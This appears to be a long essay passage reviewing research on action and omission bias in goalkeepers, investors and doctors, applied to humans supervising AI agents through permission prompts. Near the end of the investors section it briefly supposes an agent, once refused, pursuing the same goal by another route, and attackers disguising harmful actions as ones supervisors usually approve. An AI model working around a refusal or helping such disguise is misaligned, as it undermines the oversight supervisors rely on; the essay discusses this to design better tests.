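The best-known evidence that this affects decisions is Ritov and Baron's vaccine scenario, in which people turned down a vaccine that was safer than the flu. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb doubt that omission bias explains people's vaccine choices. As Feldman and Albarracín describe the dispute, Baron and Ritov think the social norm in these cases is not to vaccinate, while Connolly and Reb think it is to vaccinate. Each side also tried changing what seemed normal, by varying either the standard treatment or what the participant's close friends and relatives would do. Neither found that this changed the preference between acting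 and not acting, although norm theory predicts that it should. Feldman and Albarracín suggest that people's views about vaccination were already too firm for a sentence in a scenario to change.

Outside vaccination the evidence is less disputed. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman) replicated omission bias in judgments of morality and blame. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 results from 21 samples. On average, people favoured omissions over harmful acts by 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. If the ratings follow normal curves, a randomly chosen judgment of a harmful act would be harsher than one of an equally harmful omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The interval for this figure runs from roughly 54% to 71%,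 so the true effect could be slight or quite large.

The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. People seem readier to condemn someone else for a harmful act than to avoid such an act themselves. A supervisor who holds back may therefore be less concerned about the harm than about having to explain it.

Yeung and colleagues found some signs of publication bias, so studies with striking results may be overrepresented. They also had too few studies to be confident about what strengthens or weakens the effect. An early poster of their analysis, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, suggests that omission bias is weaker when the decision-maker has a lot of responsibility for the person at risk, when no clearly bad outcome is in view, or when each participant sees only an act or only an omission. Supervisors normally see one request at a time, so experiments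 that present an act and an omission side by side may exaggerate how much supervisors would hold back.

People may also hold back for reasons other than a dislike of doing harm. Anderson's review, *The psychology of doing nothing* (2003), distinguishes four forms of decision avoidance. People postpone a choice, stay with the status quo, prefer harmful omissions to harmful acts, or pass up an opportunity because they have already missed a better one. Anderson attributes all four to a mixture of cost–benefit calculation, anticipated regret and the difficulty of choosing. Because avoiding a decision can result partly from calculation, it need not be a mistake. For example, the supervisor who waited an hour for the owner of the files was right to postpone the choice.

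Inaction inertia is the tendency to pass up an opportunity after missing a better one. Suppose a supervisor ignored an agent's offer to repair a fault when the repair would have taken ten minutes. The fault has since spread, and the repair now takes thirty. It may still be well worth doing, but accepting it means admitting that the first offer was better. Feldman and colleagues contrast this with action inertia, in which people who have agreed to something small go on to agree to something similar but larger. An agent's requests often come in that order. It may ask to list the contents of a folder, then to move some of them, then to delete the rest. A supervisor who has said yes twice may start to feel that refusing is the unusual choice, though nobody seems to have tested this with agents.

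### Why people act

Anthony Patt and Richard Zeckhauser observe in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions* (2000) that people usually have good reasons to act. Acting often improves matters, and it lets others see a person's effort and give them credit for the result. A bias arises when people carry the habit of acting into situations where these reasons no longer apply. They supported the argument with surveys about hypothetical environmental decisions.

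Supervisors can get more credit for stopping an agent than for letting it act. Someone who stops an agent forty times a week has something to show their manager, while someone who watches just as closely and finds no reason to stop it does not. The manager would have to examine the agent's work to distinguish the second supervisor from someone who wasn't watching at all.

However, the person who acts does not always get the credit. Sepehrinia and colleagues cite research in which people gained in reputation by sticking to a course of action. A supervisor who keeps interrupting an agent and changing its instructions could look diligent to one manager and indecisive to another.

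People may also prefer to act when no one is watching and they expect no result. In April 2015 Reddit put up a button that restarted a sixty-second countdown whenever anyone pressed it. Pressing it did nothing else, yet the countdown took two months to reach zero. Sunderrajan and Albarracín open *Are Actions Better than Inactions?* with this example of a liking for action, then report four experiments on equally trivial behaviour.

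In the first study, 465 people imagined either flipping a switch or not flipping one, and rated the behaviour from 1 (completely negative) to 7 (completely positive). Some also read about the outcome, such as saving energy by turning off the lights in an empty room, or wasting it by turning them on.

| What participants knew about the result | Flipping the switch | Not flipping the switch |
|---|---|---|
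| Nothing | 5.40 | 4.34 |
| It was good | 6.40 | 5.82 |
| It was bad | 3.13 | 3.19 |

When people had no other information, they rated action more than a point higher than inaction. The gap shrank when they knew the result was good and disappeared when they knew it was bad. Sunderrajan and Albarracín conclude that when information is missing, people assume that actions turn out well and inactions badly.

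They also found that people see action as more deliberate than inaction. When participants in a second experiment read that they had pressed a button for no particular purpose, they rated pressing it no better than leaving it alone. A third experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 990 Americans, varied both purpose and result. People again preferred flipping the switch when they knew neither (5.31 to 3.68), and the result affected their ratings more than the purpose did. In *The value of action*, Sunderrajan (2019) had likewise found that drawing attention to purpose does not always reduce the preference for action.

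Participants rated not flipping a switch lower than flipping it. Asking somebody to imagine not flipping a switch is a little odd, and may suggest that there was a reason to flip it. If so, the low rating reflects a supposed lapse rather than a dislike of inaction. Sunderrajan and Albarracín disagree, because participants were free to imagine good reasons for leaving the switch alone and still rated it lower.

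In the fourth experiment, participants chose whether to answer questions by clicking the correct button or by checking whether it was already selected. Just over 75% chose to click, the more active option, but they did not enjoy the task significantly more than those who checked (2.99 versus 2.79 out of 5). The experiment shows a preference for activity but not an action bias, because participants could not choose to wait and neither task had a better expected result.

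In a better-known experiment with the same problem, participants had nothing to do but sit and think, and some chose to give themselves electric shocks. Sunderrajan and Albarracín point out that this may show only how much people dislike being bored, rather than a preference for action for its own sake. Someone who watches an agent work for hours could also get bored and interrupt it needlessly, just as someone with action bias would. An experimenter could separate the two causes by giving the supervisor something else to do. This would reduce interruptions caused by boredom, while those caused by action bias should remain.

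### Which way each condition pushes

People generally prefer action but avoid it in the vaccine scenario. Feldman and colleagues reconcile these findings by proposing that action is the usual norm until harm becomes possible, when inaction becomes the norm. The switch experiments partly support this. Knowing that the result was bad removed the preference for action, but it did not make people prefer inaction. Supervisors may therefore be more likely to approve when a permission prompt merely asks whether to continue than when it describes what could go wrong, though this is a guess based on ratings of light switches.

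A supervisor's role could matter as much as the wording. Someone who set an agent to work wants the job finished, and the people waiting for it expect progress. If the agent asks before acting, this encourages the supervisor to approve. A company that employs someone to watch agents may expect to see interventions, as crowds expect a goalkeeper to dive and patients expect a doctor to do something. If the agent acts unless stopped, that expectation encourages the supervisor to stop it.

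In the table, acting means changing what would happen by default. Each entry shows whether a condition pushes people toward acting or holding back, but not whether they would be wrong to follow that push. Most entries come from scenarios, and those about role and blame for inaction have the least evidence.

| Condition | Pushes towards acting | Pushes towards holding back | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
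| Previous outcome | Leaving things alone has just led to a bad result that is relevant to this decision | The last result was good, or there wasn't one | Zeelenberg and colleagues, with later replications by Feldman |
| Role | The job calls for visible effort, or the person is responsible for whoever might be harmed | The job calls for caution | Patt and Zeckhauser's argument about credit; tentative signs in the omission-bias poster |
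| Expectations of others | Colleagues, family or society value initiative | They value caution | Feldman and Albarracín |
| The person's own habits | They usually act in such cases | They usually leave things alone | Feldman |
| Who is blamed | Others blame the person who failed to act, as some doctors fear | Others blame the person whose act did the harm | Yeung and colleagues, for blame after harmful acts |
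| Which option is the default | Seldom, unless the default itself looks like neglect | Usually, because people tend to stay with a preset option | Feldman and colleagues |
| What the person knows about the result | Nothing, so they assume that acting will turn out well | Harm is possible | Sunderrajan and Albarracín; Feldman and colleagues |

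## Goalkeepers and investors: tests outside the laboratory

In most regret experiments, people judge invented characters and lose nothing if they judge badly. Professional goalkeepers and private investors have careers and savings at stake, and many of them face the same kind of decision repeatedly. If they still act when waiting would work better, action bias is not just a product of unusual questionnaires.

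### The goalkeepers

In a football penalty, a player shoots from 11 metres with only the goalkeeper in the way. The ball reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper must decide at about the moment of the kick whether to dive left, dive right or stay in the centre. In *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007) examined how well goalkeepers make this choice. They searched television archives for penalties from top leagues and championships, and three judges marked where each ball went and what the goalkeeper did. Of 311 kicks, they excluded 18 that missed the goal and 7 on which the judges disagreed too widely, leaving 286.

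The table shows what happened, with left and right as the goalkeeper sees them.

| Goalkeeper's choice | Times chosen | Kicks to the left | Kicks to the centre | Kicks to the right | Saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dive left | 141 (49.3%) | 54 | 41 | 46 | 20 (14.2%) |
| Stay in the centre | 18 (6.3%) | 1 | 10 | 7 | 6 (33.3%) |
| Dive right | 127 (44.4%) | 37 | 31 | 59 | 16 (12.6%) |
| All | 286 | 92 | 82 | 112 | 42 (14.7%) |

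Goalkeepers saved a third of penalties when they stayed in the centre and about 13% when they dived. Bar-Eli and colleagues concluded that staying was the best choice given how kickers behaved, yet goalkeepers dived almost 94% of the time. That rate doesn't fit one explanation the researchers considered, that goalkeepers match their choices to the kicks, as people often do in guessing games. Goalkeepers doing that would have stayed in the centre for about 29% of penalties, the share of kicks that went there.

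The researchers explain the excess diving with norm theory. Goalkeepers normally dive, so conceding a goal feels worse after standing still. To test this, they surveyed 32 leading goalkeepers in Israel. Diving seemed more normal than staying to 25 of them, and 7 thought the opposite. The goalkeepers also rated how bad they would feel about conceding a goal after diving left, diving right or staying in the centre. Seventeen gave all three choices the same rating, in most cases the worst possible. Of the other 15, 11 would feel worse after staying and 4 after diving, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. These answers fit the explanation, but they don't show whether goalkeepers knew they were giving up saves. A goalkeeper who wrongly believes that diving works better would also dive too often.

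### What staying would have saved

The 33% save rate comes from only 18 penalties. If one more of them had gone in, the difference between staying and diving would no longer have been statistically significant.

The goalkeepers also chose when to stay in the centre. When they did, 10 of the 18 kicks (56%) came there, compared with 27% when they dived. This may have been luck, or some goalkeepers may have guessed from the run-up that the ball was coming straight at them. Bar-Eli and colleagues think goalkeepers sometimes pick up such cues. Either way, goalkeepers who dived would probably not have saved a third of their penalties by staying, because fewer of those kicks came to the centre.

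A fairer estimate applies the same mix of kicks to every choice. Goalkeepers who stayed saved 6 of 10 kicks to the centre and none of the 8 to the sides. Since 28.7% of all kicks went to the centre, a goalkeeper who always stayed would save about 17.2% of kicks (0.287 × 0.60). The same method gives 12.3% for diving left and 10.9% for diving right. Staying still has the highest save rate, but its lead over diving left shrinks from 19 percentage points to 5.

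Even this estimate depends on only ten kicks to the centre. The true chance of saving one could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, which would put the save rate for staying between 9% and 24%, so diving could be just as good. Goalkeepers stay so rarely that researchers would need several thousand penalties to confirm that staying is five percentage points better.

### How kickers would respond

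Kickers would stop shooting at the centre if goalkeepers always stayed there. Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to how kickers behaved at the time. But a small change in that behaviour would alter the result. On the estimates above, staying is no longer the best choice if the share of kicks to the centre falls from 29% to below about 21%.

Game theory describes a stable outcome, called a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which both players vary their choices so that neither can gain by changing how often they make each one. For the goalkeeper, this means making the chance of a save the same wherever the kicker aims. Let l, m and r be the shares of penalties for which the goalkeeper dives left, stays in the middle and dives right. With the save rates from the 286 kicks, the condition is:

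0.296l = 0.098l + 0.600m + 0.032r = 0.254r

Since the three shares add up to 1, the solution is to dive left 41% of the time, stay 11% and dive right 48%. This calculation leaves out the 18 kicks that missed the goal. If kickers had aimed all of those at the sides, the centre would be a relatively safer target, so goalkeepers would need to stay about 22% of the time.

Goalkeepers stayed in the center 6% of the time. The right benchmark is something like 11% or 22%, not 100%, so they may have stayed too rarely, but most of their dives could be part of a sound strategy.

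Two earlier studies had found that players mix their choices much as game theory predicts. Bar-Eli and colleagues replied that these studies effectively covered only left and right, because one left out the centre and goalkeepers in the other stayed there for only about 2% of kicks. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) then included the centre in a game-theoretic analysis of the data from all three studies and another 1,043 penalties from Germany's Bundesliga. It found that goalkeepers were on average very close to their best strategy. On this view, diving is a rule of thumb that helps goalkeepers save penalties, and Bar-Eli and colleagues were wrong to treat the kicker's choice as fixed.

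The most recent challenge, Singh and Mukherjee's *Replication* (2026), appeared in the *Journal of Economic Psychology*, which had also published the original study. *Replication* concludes that "jumping is not a sub-optimal action for goalkeepers" and that frequent diving does not indicate a bias. FORRT's *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* records the outcome as mixed, "statistically successful but flawed". This suggests that the original statistical pattern appeared again but did not support the original conclusion. A larger sample alone could not settle the dispute, because even if goalkeepers in every league dived 94% of the time, diving might not be a mistake.

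The idea of a goalkeeper bias still has defenders. *Penalty kicks as cross-fertilization*, a review of the research, accepts that neither player should be predictable but describes staying in the centre as a good strategy. These points are compatible because one goalkeeper facing one penalty can't change kickers' habits. If too many of them shoot at the centre, he should take advantage by staying there. The 286 penalties hint at such an opportunity but are too few to establish it.

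### A goalkeeper's own interests

Suppose staying really does save 17.2% of penalties and diving left saves 12.3%. A goalkeeper might still prefer to dive, because spectators can see that he tried. He concedes 82.8% of the time if he stays and 87.7% if he dives, so if conceding while standing still is 6% worse for him than conceding while diving, the extra blame cancels out the benefit of the extra saves. If staying saved 33%, conceding while standing still would have to be about 29% worse to cancel it out.

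Diving would then be a mistake for the team, which wants as many saves as possible, but it could be a reasonable way for the goalkeeper to protect his reputation. The survey cannot show which description fits, because it covered how goalkeepers would feel but not how many saves they would give up to avoid that feeling.

Some evidence suggests that kickers make this kind of trade. *Stirling research on penalty kicks scores at global conference*, from the University of Stirling, reports that the average kicker gives up one percentage point in the chance of scoring to cut the chance of missing the goal by three points. A shot that the goalkeeper saves looks less like the kicker's own error than a shot over the bar. Kickers have to shoot either way, so this isn't action bias, but it suggests that professionals will accept a slightly worse result to avoid looking foolish.

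### The households that traded most

Investors would often do better to leave their shares alone. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) studied 66,465 American households with accounts at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. At those rates, $10,000 would grow over six years to about $19,100 for the most active traders and $26,900 in the market. Before trading costs, households earned similar returns however often they traded, so the extra trades mostly did not cover their costs.

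Barber and Odean's study gives a much better estimate of the results of inaction than the goalkeeper study does. It compares households' returns with what they would have earned by keeping the shares they held at the start of each year. Share prices are public, and one household's decision to keep its shares hardly affects them, but a goalkeeper who stays in the centre more often may change where the next kicker aims.

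The losses show that these households traded too much, but not why. Barber and Odean attribute the trading to overconfidence, meaning that investors overrate their own information and so expect their trades to earn more than they do. An overconfident investor may have no liking for action, but want the best return and misjudge which choice will bring it. An investor with action bias would trade even without expecting to gain, because doing nothing feels like neglect. Both investors would have the same record of frequent trades and poor returns, and so would someone who trades for fun.

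Researchers could separate overconfidence from action bias by asking investors for a forecast before each trade. Suppose selling one share and buying another costs 4% of the money involved. An investor who expects the new share to do 10% better, and is repeatedly wrong, is overconfident. One who expects it to do only 2% better and switches anyway is acting against their own forecast. This could be action bias, though the researchers would still have to rule out other motives, such as enjoyment or tax.

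It would help to ask the same question about supervisors. In the earlier example of the leftover files, the approval threshold was 99.2%. Suppose the true probability that the deletion is sound is 98%. A supervisor who approves it because they are 99.9% sure has overestimated that probability, while one who correctly estimates 98% and approves anyway has set too low a threshold. Better information about the files would help the first supervisor but might make no difference to the second.

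### Estimating what waiting would have brought

To show action bias in real decisions, researchers need a credible estimate of what would have happened if people had not acted. The trading study has one, while the goalkeeper study relies on 18 penalties where the goalkeepers themselves chose not to dive. Neither study measures action bias in people who supervise AI agents, but anyone who looks for it in supervisors' records will need the same kind of estimate.

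Records of permission prompts resemble the penalty data in this respect. Claude Code users refuse only a small share of requests, presumably the ones that look worst, so the results of those refusals are a poor guide to what would have happened if users had refused the requests they approved. An employer could get a better estimate by delaying a random sample of approved requests for an hour, provided the delay was harmless and the supervisors had agreed to the test. Because the sample would be random, the delayed requests should resemble the rest, apart from the delay. The employer could then compare the results, including any new information that arrived during the hour and any work the delay held up.

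For actions too dangerous to test on the real system, such as deleting customer records, the employer could run the agent on two copies of the system, with the action approved in one and refused in the other. The agent would have to keep working in both copies, because after a refusal it may try another way to reach the same goal, which could be safer or more dangerous. People who try to trick agents into harmful actions may also adapt, as kickers would, by disguising those actions as the kind supervisors usually approve. A test with a fixed set of requests would miss this, so its estimate might not hold for long once supervisors changed their habits.

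## Commission bias in medicine

Doctors usually know more than goalkeepers do about what will happen if they wait, because researchers have followed many illnesses both with and without treatment. This makes medicine a good field for studying commission bias, the medical name for action bias. But doctors also have other reasons to act, such as fees, fear of lawsuits and requests from patients. None of the studies involved supervising an AI agent, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

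### The tonsil survey

In the early twentieth century, doctors routinely removed children's tonsils. The best-known evidence that they removed too many comes from the American Child Health Association's *Physical defects* (1934), a study of schoolchildren in New York City. Of 1,000 children, about 610 had already had the operation. School doctors examined the other 390 and recommended it for nearly half.

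According to John Wennberg's book *Tracking Medicine*, quoted in the blog post *Tonsillectomy* (2011), the Association then sent the children whom the first doctors had judged healthy to a second group of doctors, to check that nobody had been missed. The second group recommended surgery for 40% of them. After a third examination, only 65 of the 1,000 children still had their tonsils and no recommendation to remove them. *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence* takes this last figure from a 1945 article by Harry Bakwin.

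If the first doctors had found the children who needed surgery, later doctors should have recommended it for few of the rest. Yet every group recommended it for a similar share. Picking 45% of the remaining children at random in each round would also have left 65 (390, then 215, then 118, then 65). So the survey is good evidence that doctors could not tell which children needed the operation, which is a problem of sensitivity. It is weaker evidence that they preferred to operate when waiting was better. Many doctors then expected surgery to help because they believed infected tonsils caused illness elsewhere in the body, and their reasons for operating included arthritis and stomach ache with fever.

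The survey also re-examined only the children whom doctors had judged healthy. A second opinion might equally have spared many of those recommended for surgery.

Ayanian and Berwick (1991), in *Do physicians have a bias toward action?*, tested for bias both toward and against action. They wrote cases about three common decisions in children's medicine: whether to put drainage tubes in a child's ears, order an X-ray or send the child to an emergency room. One group of doctors rated how likely they would be to act in each case. Other doctors then saw either the cases where the first group was least likely to act or the cases where it was most likely to.

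The second group was more active than the first in the low-rated cases about ear tubes (p = 0.004) and, less clearly, X-rays (p = 0.076), but no less active in the high-rated ones. If doctors merely disagreed at random, the second group should also have been less active in the high-rated cases. This asymmetry is better evidence of a lean towards action than anything in the tonsil survey, but it could also have arisen if doctors agree about when a child plainly needs treatment and disagree about milder cases. The study compared two groups of doctors with each other, so it does not establish which group was right.

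### Complaints that nobody can explain

Commission bias should be easiest to see when a doctor has no diagnosis and no emergency. In *Unexplained complaints in primary care*, Kiderman, Ilan and colleagues (2013) chose five such cases from 60 patients in their own practices and sent them to 130 primary care doctors in Israel. The 100 who replied suggested an average of 22 different diagnoses for each case. They could choose several responses, such as ordering tests and asking for a specialist's opinion, or just see the patient again later.

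| Complaint | Tests | Trial treatment | Specialist | Follow-up only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numb patch behind the knee | 46% | 14% | 30% | 34% |
| Nausea for a month | 75% | 44% | 36% | 2% |
| Pain in the side for two years | 40% | 28% | 48% | 11% |
| Rash on a three-year-old | 24% | 34% | 56% | 9% |
| Strange coating in the mouth | 38% | 23% | 71% | 6% |

On average, 87% of the doctors chose some kind of action and 13% chose follow-up only. All five patients had recovered without specific treatment.

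That recovery doesn't prove the doctors were wrong to act, because they could not have known about it. Kiderman and colleagues also accept that some unexplained complaints justify investigation. A 69-year-old woman who has felt sick for a month, like the patient in the second case, might have a tumour. The count is also skewed towards action, because a doctor who ordered one blood test and otherwise planned to wait was counted as having acted.

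Ordering a test is closer to the supervisor's "check first" than to approving a deletion, but a medical test can do harm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients with a vague complaint have a serious disease, and a test detects 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. About 50 patients without the disease will get an alarming result, and many will go on to further tests with risks of their own. Whether the test is worth doing depends on how much the 9 gain from early detection and how much the 50 suffer. Kiderman and colleagues measured a strong preference for action, but they did not make this calculation for their cases, so they did not establish how much of that preference was a mistake.

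The trial treatments look more like commission bias than the tests do. On average, 29% of doctors would have prescribed something, although they had little idea what was wrong. They rated their confidence in their diagnoses at 4.3 out of 10 and in their plans at 5.6. Being more confident in the plan than in the diagnosis can be reasonable, since one blood test may be the right next step for several diseases, but it is harder to justify for a drug that works against only one of them.

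### Patients who choose harm

Two studies of patients come closer to measuring action bias because the researchers decided in advance which choice was better. In *Cure me even if it kills me* (2005), Fagerlin and colleagues asked 112 prospective jurors in Philadelphia and 218 visitors to a Detroit airport to imagine having cancer. The treatment offered was either surgery or medication, and it either raised or lowered their chance of survival.

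When treatment lowered the chance of survival, 65% of people still chose it if it was surgery, and 38% if it was medication. When treatment raised the chance of survival, 10% refused surgery and 27% refused medication. Wrongly choosing treatment was much more common than wrongly refusing it for surgery, but only somewhat more common for medication.

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell harmful from beneficial treatment (d′) from how much they lean towards accepting treatment (c). If refusing a harmful treatment counts as a hit and refusing a beneficial one as a false alarm, d′ is about the same for surgery (0.90) and medication (0.92), but c is 0.83 for surgery and only 0.15 for medication. These figures describe groups rather than individuals, but they suggest that how drastic an action feels can change people's willingness to take it without changing how well they can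 tell whether it is harmful.

Fagerlin and colleagues concluded that few people can imagine doing nothing about a cancer. They also observed that patients may care about whether they reach an outcome actively or passively, as well as about the outcome itself. A patient who would rather die after an operation than while waiting is not necessarily making a mistake, since it is the patient's own life. The experiment therefore shows action bias only if the choices are judged by survival alone.

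In *Action bias in the public's clinically inappropriate expectations for antibiotics* (2020), Thorpe, Sirota and colleagues report two experiments, with 424 and 434 participants, in which people imagined having an infection and chose between resting and taking antibiotics. Some were told only that a virus had caused the infection. Others were also told that antibiotics would not help and could harm them. People given the fuller information were less likely to want antibiotics, but about 10% of them still did.

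Ignorance therefore explains many of the unnecessary requests. *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment* (Theodoropoulou, 2025) cites a British study in which explaining when antibiotics are needed also reduced requests for them. The remaining 10% are more likely to show action bias, though some may have ignored or disbelieved what they read. Thorpe and colleagues asked participants about both possibilities, as well as about social norms and wanting to act, and concluded that action bias underlies the preference.

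Their follow-up experiments make that conclusion less certain. With 150 and then 732 participants, they described rest as an active treatment. If people wanted antibiotics because resting felt like doing nothing, this should have reduced demand, but about 10% still wanted them. Thorpe and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is hard to counteract. Alternatively, calling rest a treatment may not make it feel like one, or these people may have wanted medicine in particular rather than action in general.

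### When lung specialists leave things alone

*Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine* (2005) appears to contradict all this. Aberegg and colleagues sent case descriptions to 500 randomly selected American lung specialists, of whom 125 replied. Each case had two versions, and each doctor received one at random.

One patient in the survey was unlikely to have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and doctors had to decide whether to investigate further or send the patient home. Aberegg and colleagues considered further investigation the worse choice. An earlier report on the survey, *Omission bias influences the medical decisions of pulmonary specialists* (Aberegg and Terry, 2004), describes two versions of the case. In one, somebody had already ordered the tests, and 71% of doctors let them go ahead. In the other, the doctors would have had to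 order the tests themselves, and 53% did.

Omission bias led to more testing in the study by Aberegg and colleagues, where letting the tests continue counted as not acting. Kiderman and colleagues would have counted choosing the same tests as acting. The two studies differ less on how doctors behave than on whether "acting" means doing something or departing from the default. The same ambiguity arises when a supervisor answers a permission prompt.

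Of the doctors who had nothing under way, 53% started an investigation that the researchers thought unnecessary. That could be commission bias, or the doctors may have judged the risk of a clot differently. When the tests had already been ordered, the share who chose to investigate was 18 percentage points higher. Doctors may therefore start an unnecessary investigation because they like to act, then let it continue because they don't like to interfere.

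In the second case, doctors had to decide whether a patient in septic shock, a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection, should have a tube put into a large vein in addition to drug treatment. When they could leave the treatment as it was, 50% made the worse choice, compared with 29% when both options required them to act. Here omission bias meant too little treatment. In a third case, about tube feeding, the difference was not significant (54% and 50%).

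Aberegg and Terry think the third case explains the other two. Its two versions differed in whether the treatment had already begun, but both let the doctor choose between acting and not acting. The answers hardly differed between versions, so Aberegg and Terry suggest that doctors are drawn to inaction rather than to the status quo. One case is weak evidence for this, and only a quarter of the specialists replied. The embolism result was also only just significant (p = 0.048).

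Other research suggests that a treatment's duration does matter. Christakis and Asch (1993) found that doctors withdrawing life support would rather stop a recently started treatment than a longstanding one. If supervisors are similar, they may find it harder to halt an agent after three hours than after three minutes, even when the remaining work is equally risky.

There is not much more evidence on omission bias in doctors. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, reviewed research on emergency and intensive care and found three articles on this bias. One was by Aberegg and colleagues, one was a discussion, and one described a 15-year-old whose doctors came to think they had worried too much about a drug causing bleeding and too little about the clot it was meant to treat.

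### Fees, lawsuits and patients' wishes

Doctors who overtreat may be responding sensibly to their incentives. *Addressing the overuse-underuse paradox in healthcare* (Hofmann, 2025) argues that doctors often get blamed for doing too little but seldom for doing too much. Extra treatment can also bring in money and satisfy patients who expect something to happen. Surgeons also need to perform a certain number of procedures to keep up their skills, and doctors who are poor at examining patients rely more on tests.

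Patients' wishes have the clearest experimental support. In *Expectations for antibiotics increase their prescribing*, Sirota, Round and colleagues presented cases to family doctors (305 in the first experiment) and found that doctors were more willing to prescribe antibiotics to patients who expected them. A doctor who gives in to such a patient does not necessarily prefer action, and might just as readily do nothing for a patient who wanted to be left alone.

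Doctors may also misjudge probabilities. In *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, Brehaut, Poses and colleagues (2007) point out that doctors prescribe antibiotics to well over half of patients with sore throats, most of whom gain little from them. Yet only 30–60% of suitable patients with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation take blood thinners, which greatly reduce their risk of a stroke. A general preference for action would explain the overuse of antibiotics but not the underuse of blood thinners. Brehaut and colleagues suggest that doctors overestimate the benefits of antibiotics and the harms of blood thinners. They planned to test this by asking doctors to estimate the results of each treatment, just as asking investors for forecasts could help distinguish overconfidence from action bias.

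Childbirth is one case where these causes are hard to separate. The average caesarean rate worldwide rose from 6.7% in 1990 to 21% in 2018, and many of the operations have no medical reason. *Behavioural factors associated with fear of litigation* (Elaraby, Altieri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 56 studies of how the fear of lawsuits affects the decision to operate. Six described commission bias, in which doctors operated to "do something" instead of waiting during a labour whose outcome was uncertain. The legal environment came up in 24 studies and pressure from patients in 19.

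These counts measure how often researchers discussed each cause, so they don't show which cause matters most. Because the review covered studies about lawsuits, legal causes were bound to come up often. Only ten of the studies had evidence beyond what doctors and others said about their own fears, and the studies did not separate necessary caesareans from unnecessary ones.

In a survey of 403 obstetricians in Brazil, 67.5% thought a vaginal birth carried the higher risk of a lawsuit if complications occurred, while 0.5% thought a caesarean did. An obstetrician who thinks vaginal births carry the higher risk has a selfish reason to operate even when waiting would be better for the mother and baby. The belief may be mistaken, since Elaraby and colleagues cite evidence that unnecessary caesareans do not reduce the risk of lawsuits. But a doctor who acts on a mistaken belief is still responding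 to a perceived incentive, and better information about lawsuits could change their mind.

American evidence is similar. In one study that Elaraby and colleagues cite, 17.2% of clinicians who had been sued recommended a caesarean, compared with 11.3% of those who had not. Being sued may have made clinicians more cautious, but those who get sued may also differ from the rest in other ways.

In principle, researchers could separate these explanations by removing one reason for acting at a time.

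| Possible cause | What should reduce unnecessary treatment |
|---|---|
| Payment | Doctors earn the same whether they treat or wait |
| Lawsuits | The law protects doctors who wait |
| Patients' wishes | The patient has no preference |
| Need for practice | The doctor has already performed enough procedures |
| Misjudged probabilities | The doctor gets accurate figures for treating and waiting |
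| Commission bias | None of these removes the problem |

Case studies on paper remove both fees and the risk of lawsuits, because the patients are invented. The doctors in Kiderman's survey still preferred to act, so fees and lawsuits cannot have been the direct cause. They may be the indirect cause, because doctors who have spent years working under threat of lawsuits probably answer a questionnaire the way they have learned to practise.

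### Paper cases and loose labels

The studies that best isolate a preference for action are hypothetical. Ayanian and Berwick, Kiderman, Fagerlin, Thorpe and Aberegg all asked people what they would do, and nobody received or missed a treatment as a result. Real doctors can question the patient, watch for changes and arrange to talk again the next day. Kiderman and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may behave quite differently in practice. The tonsil survey and the caesarean research concern real patients, but they provide much less information about why doctors acted, so they don't separate a preference for action from other causes.

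The term "commission bias" also has more than one definition. Elaraby and colleagues define it as a tendency towards action rather than inaction. They don't require that waiting be better, so a surgeon who rightly prefers to operate has the bias. Hofmann uses the term for doctors' greater fear of overlooking something than of overdoing something, which would include a doctor who orders a scan purely to avoid blame.

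In *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning*, Hartjes, Richir and colleagues (2024) describe a patient who has pain in his side and when urinating, but no fever. A young doctor who missed a kidney infection a few weeks earlier treats him for one to be on the safe side. They label this commission bias, though they warn that such labels often serve as explanations after the event. The label may be wrong here. If leaving a kidney infection untreated does nine times as much harm as treating one that isn't there, treatment is the better choice whenever the probability of infection is above 10%, the therapeutic threshold. Given where the pain was, the probability could well have been above that. The doctor's earlier mistake would have biased him only if it made him overestimate the risk or treat below the threshold.

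More recent reviews suggest that the problem is widespread. Awanzo and Thompson found 28 named biases in 16 articles, only 9 of which reported original research. In *Clarifying the muddle*, Amoretti and Lalumera (2026) note that researchers have named more than a hundred biases in medicine. Amoretti and Lalumera divide these biases into three groups: those that usually lead to the right answer in a suitable setting, those that distort judgment but help people act under pressure, and those that do neither. They would try to remove only the third group.

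In an emergency department, for instance, a doctor who recognises the typical signs of appendicitis may do better to act on them than to investigate every alternative. Amoretti and Lalumera usefully warn against calling every quick decision a bias, but their argument does not justify action bias, which by definition has a worse expected result than waiting. A habit of acting quickly could belong in their first or second group in one hospital and be action bias in another.

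### From doctors to supervisors

A supervisor who can't tell what a script will do is much like one of Kiderman's doctors facing 22 possible diagnoses, and may also feel that some response is better than none. But the supervisor could respond by reading the script or asking the agent to explain it, which takes time without changing any files. The 87% figure for doctors is therefore weak evidence of how often supervisors would approve a risky action. It may be better evidence of how often they would check when checking isn't worthwhile.

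Supervisors can also be blamed for missing something, but fear of that blame can affect them differently. Fear of missing an illness leads doctors to order more tests and treatment. Supervisors usually fear missing a dangerous action by the agent. If the agent asks first, this fear leads them to refuse. If the agent acts unless stopped, it leads them to interrupt needlessly, which is more like the obstetrician who operates to avoid a lawsuit. A supervisor whose manager complains mainly about delays would instead have an incentive to let the agent act.

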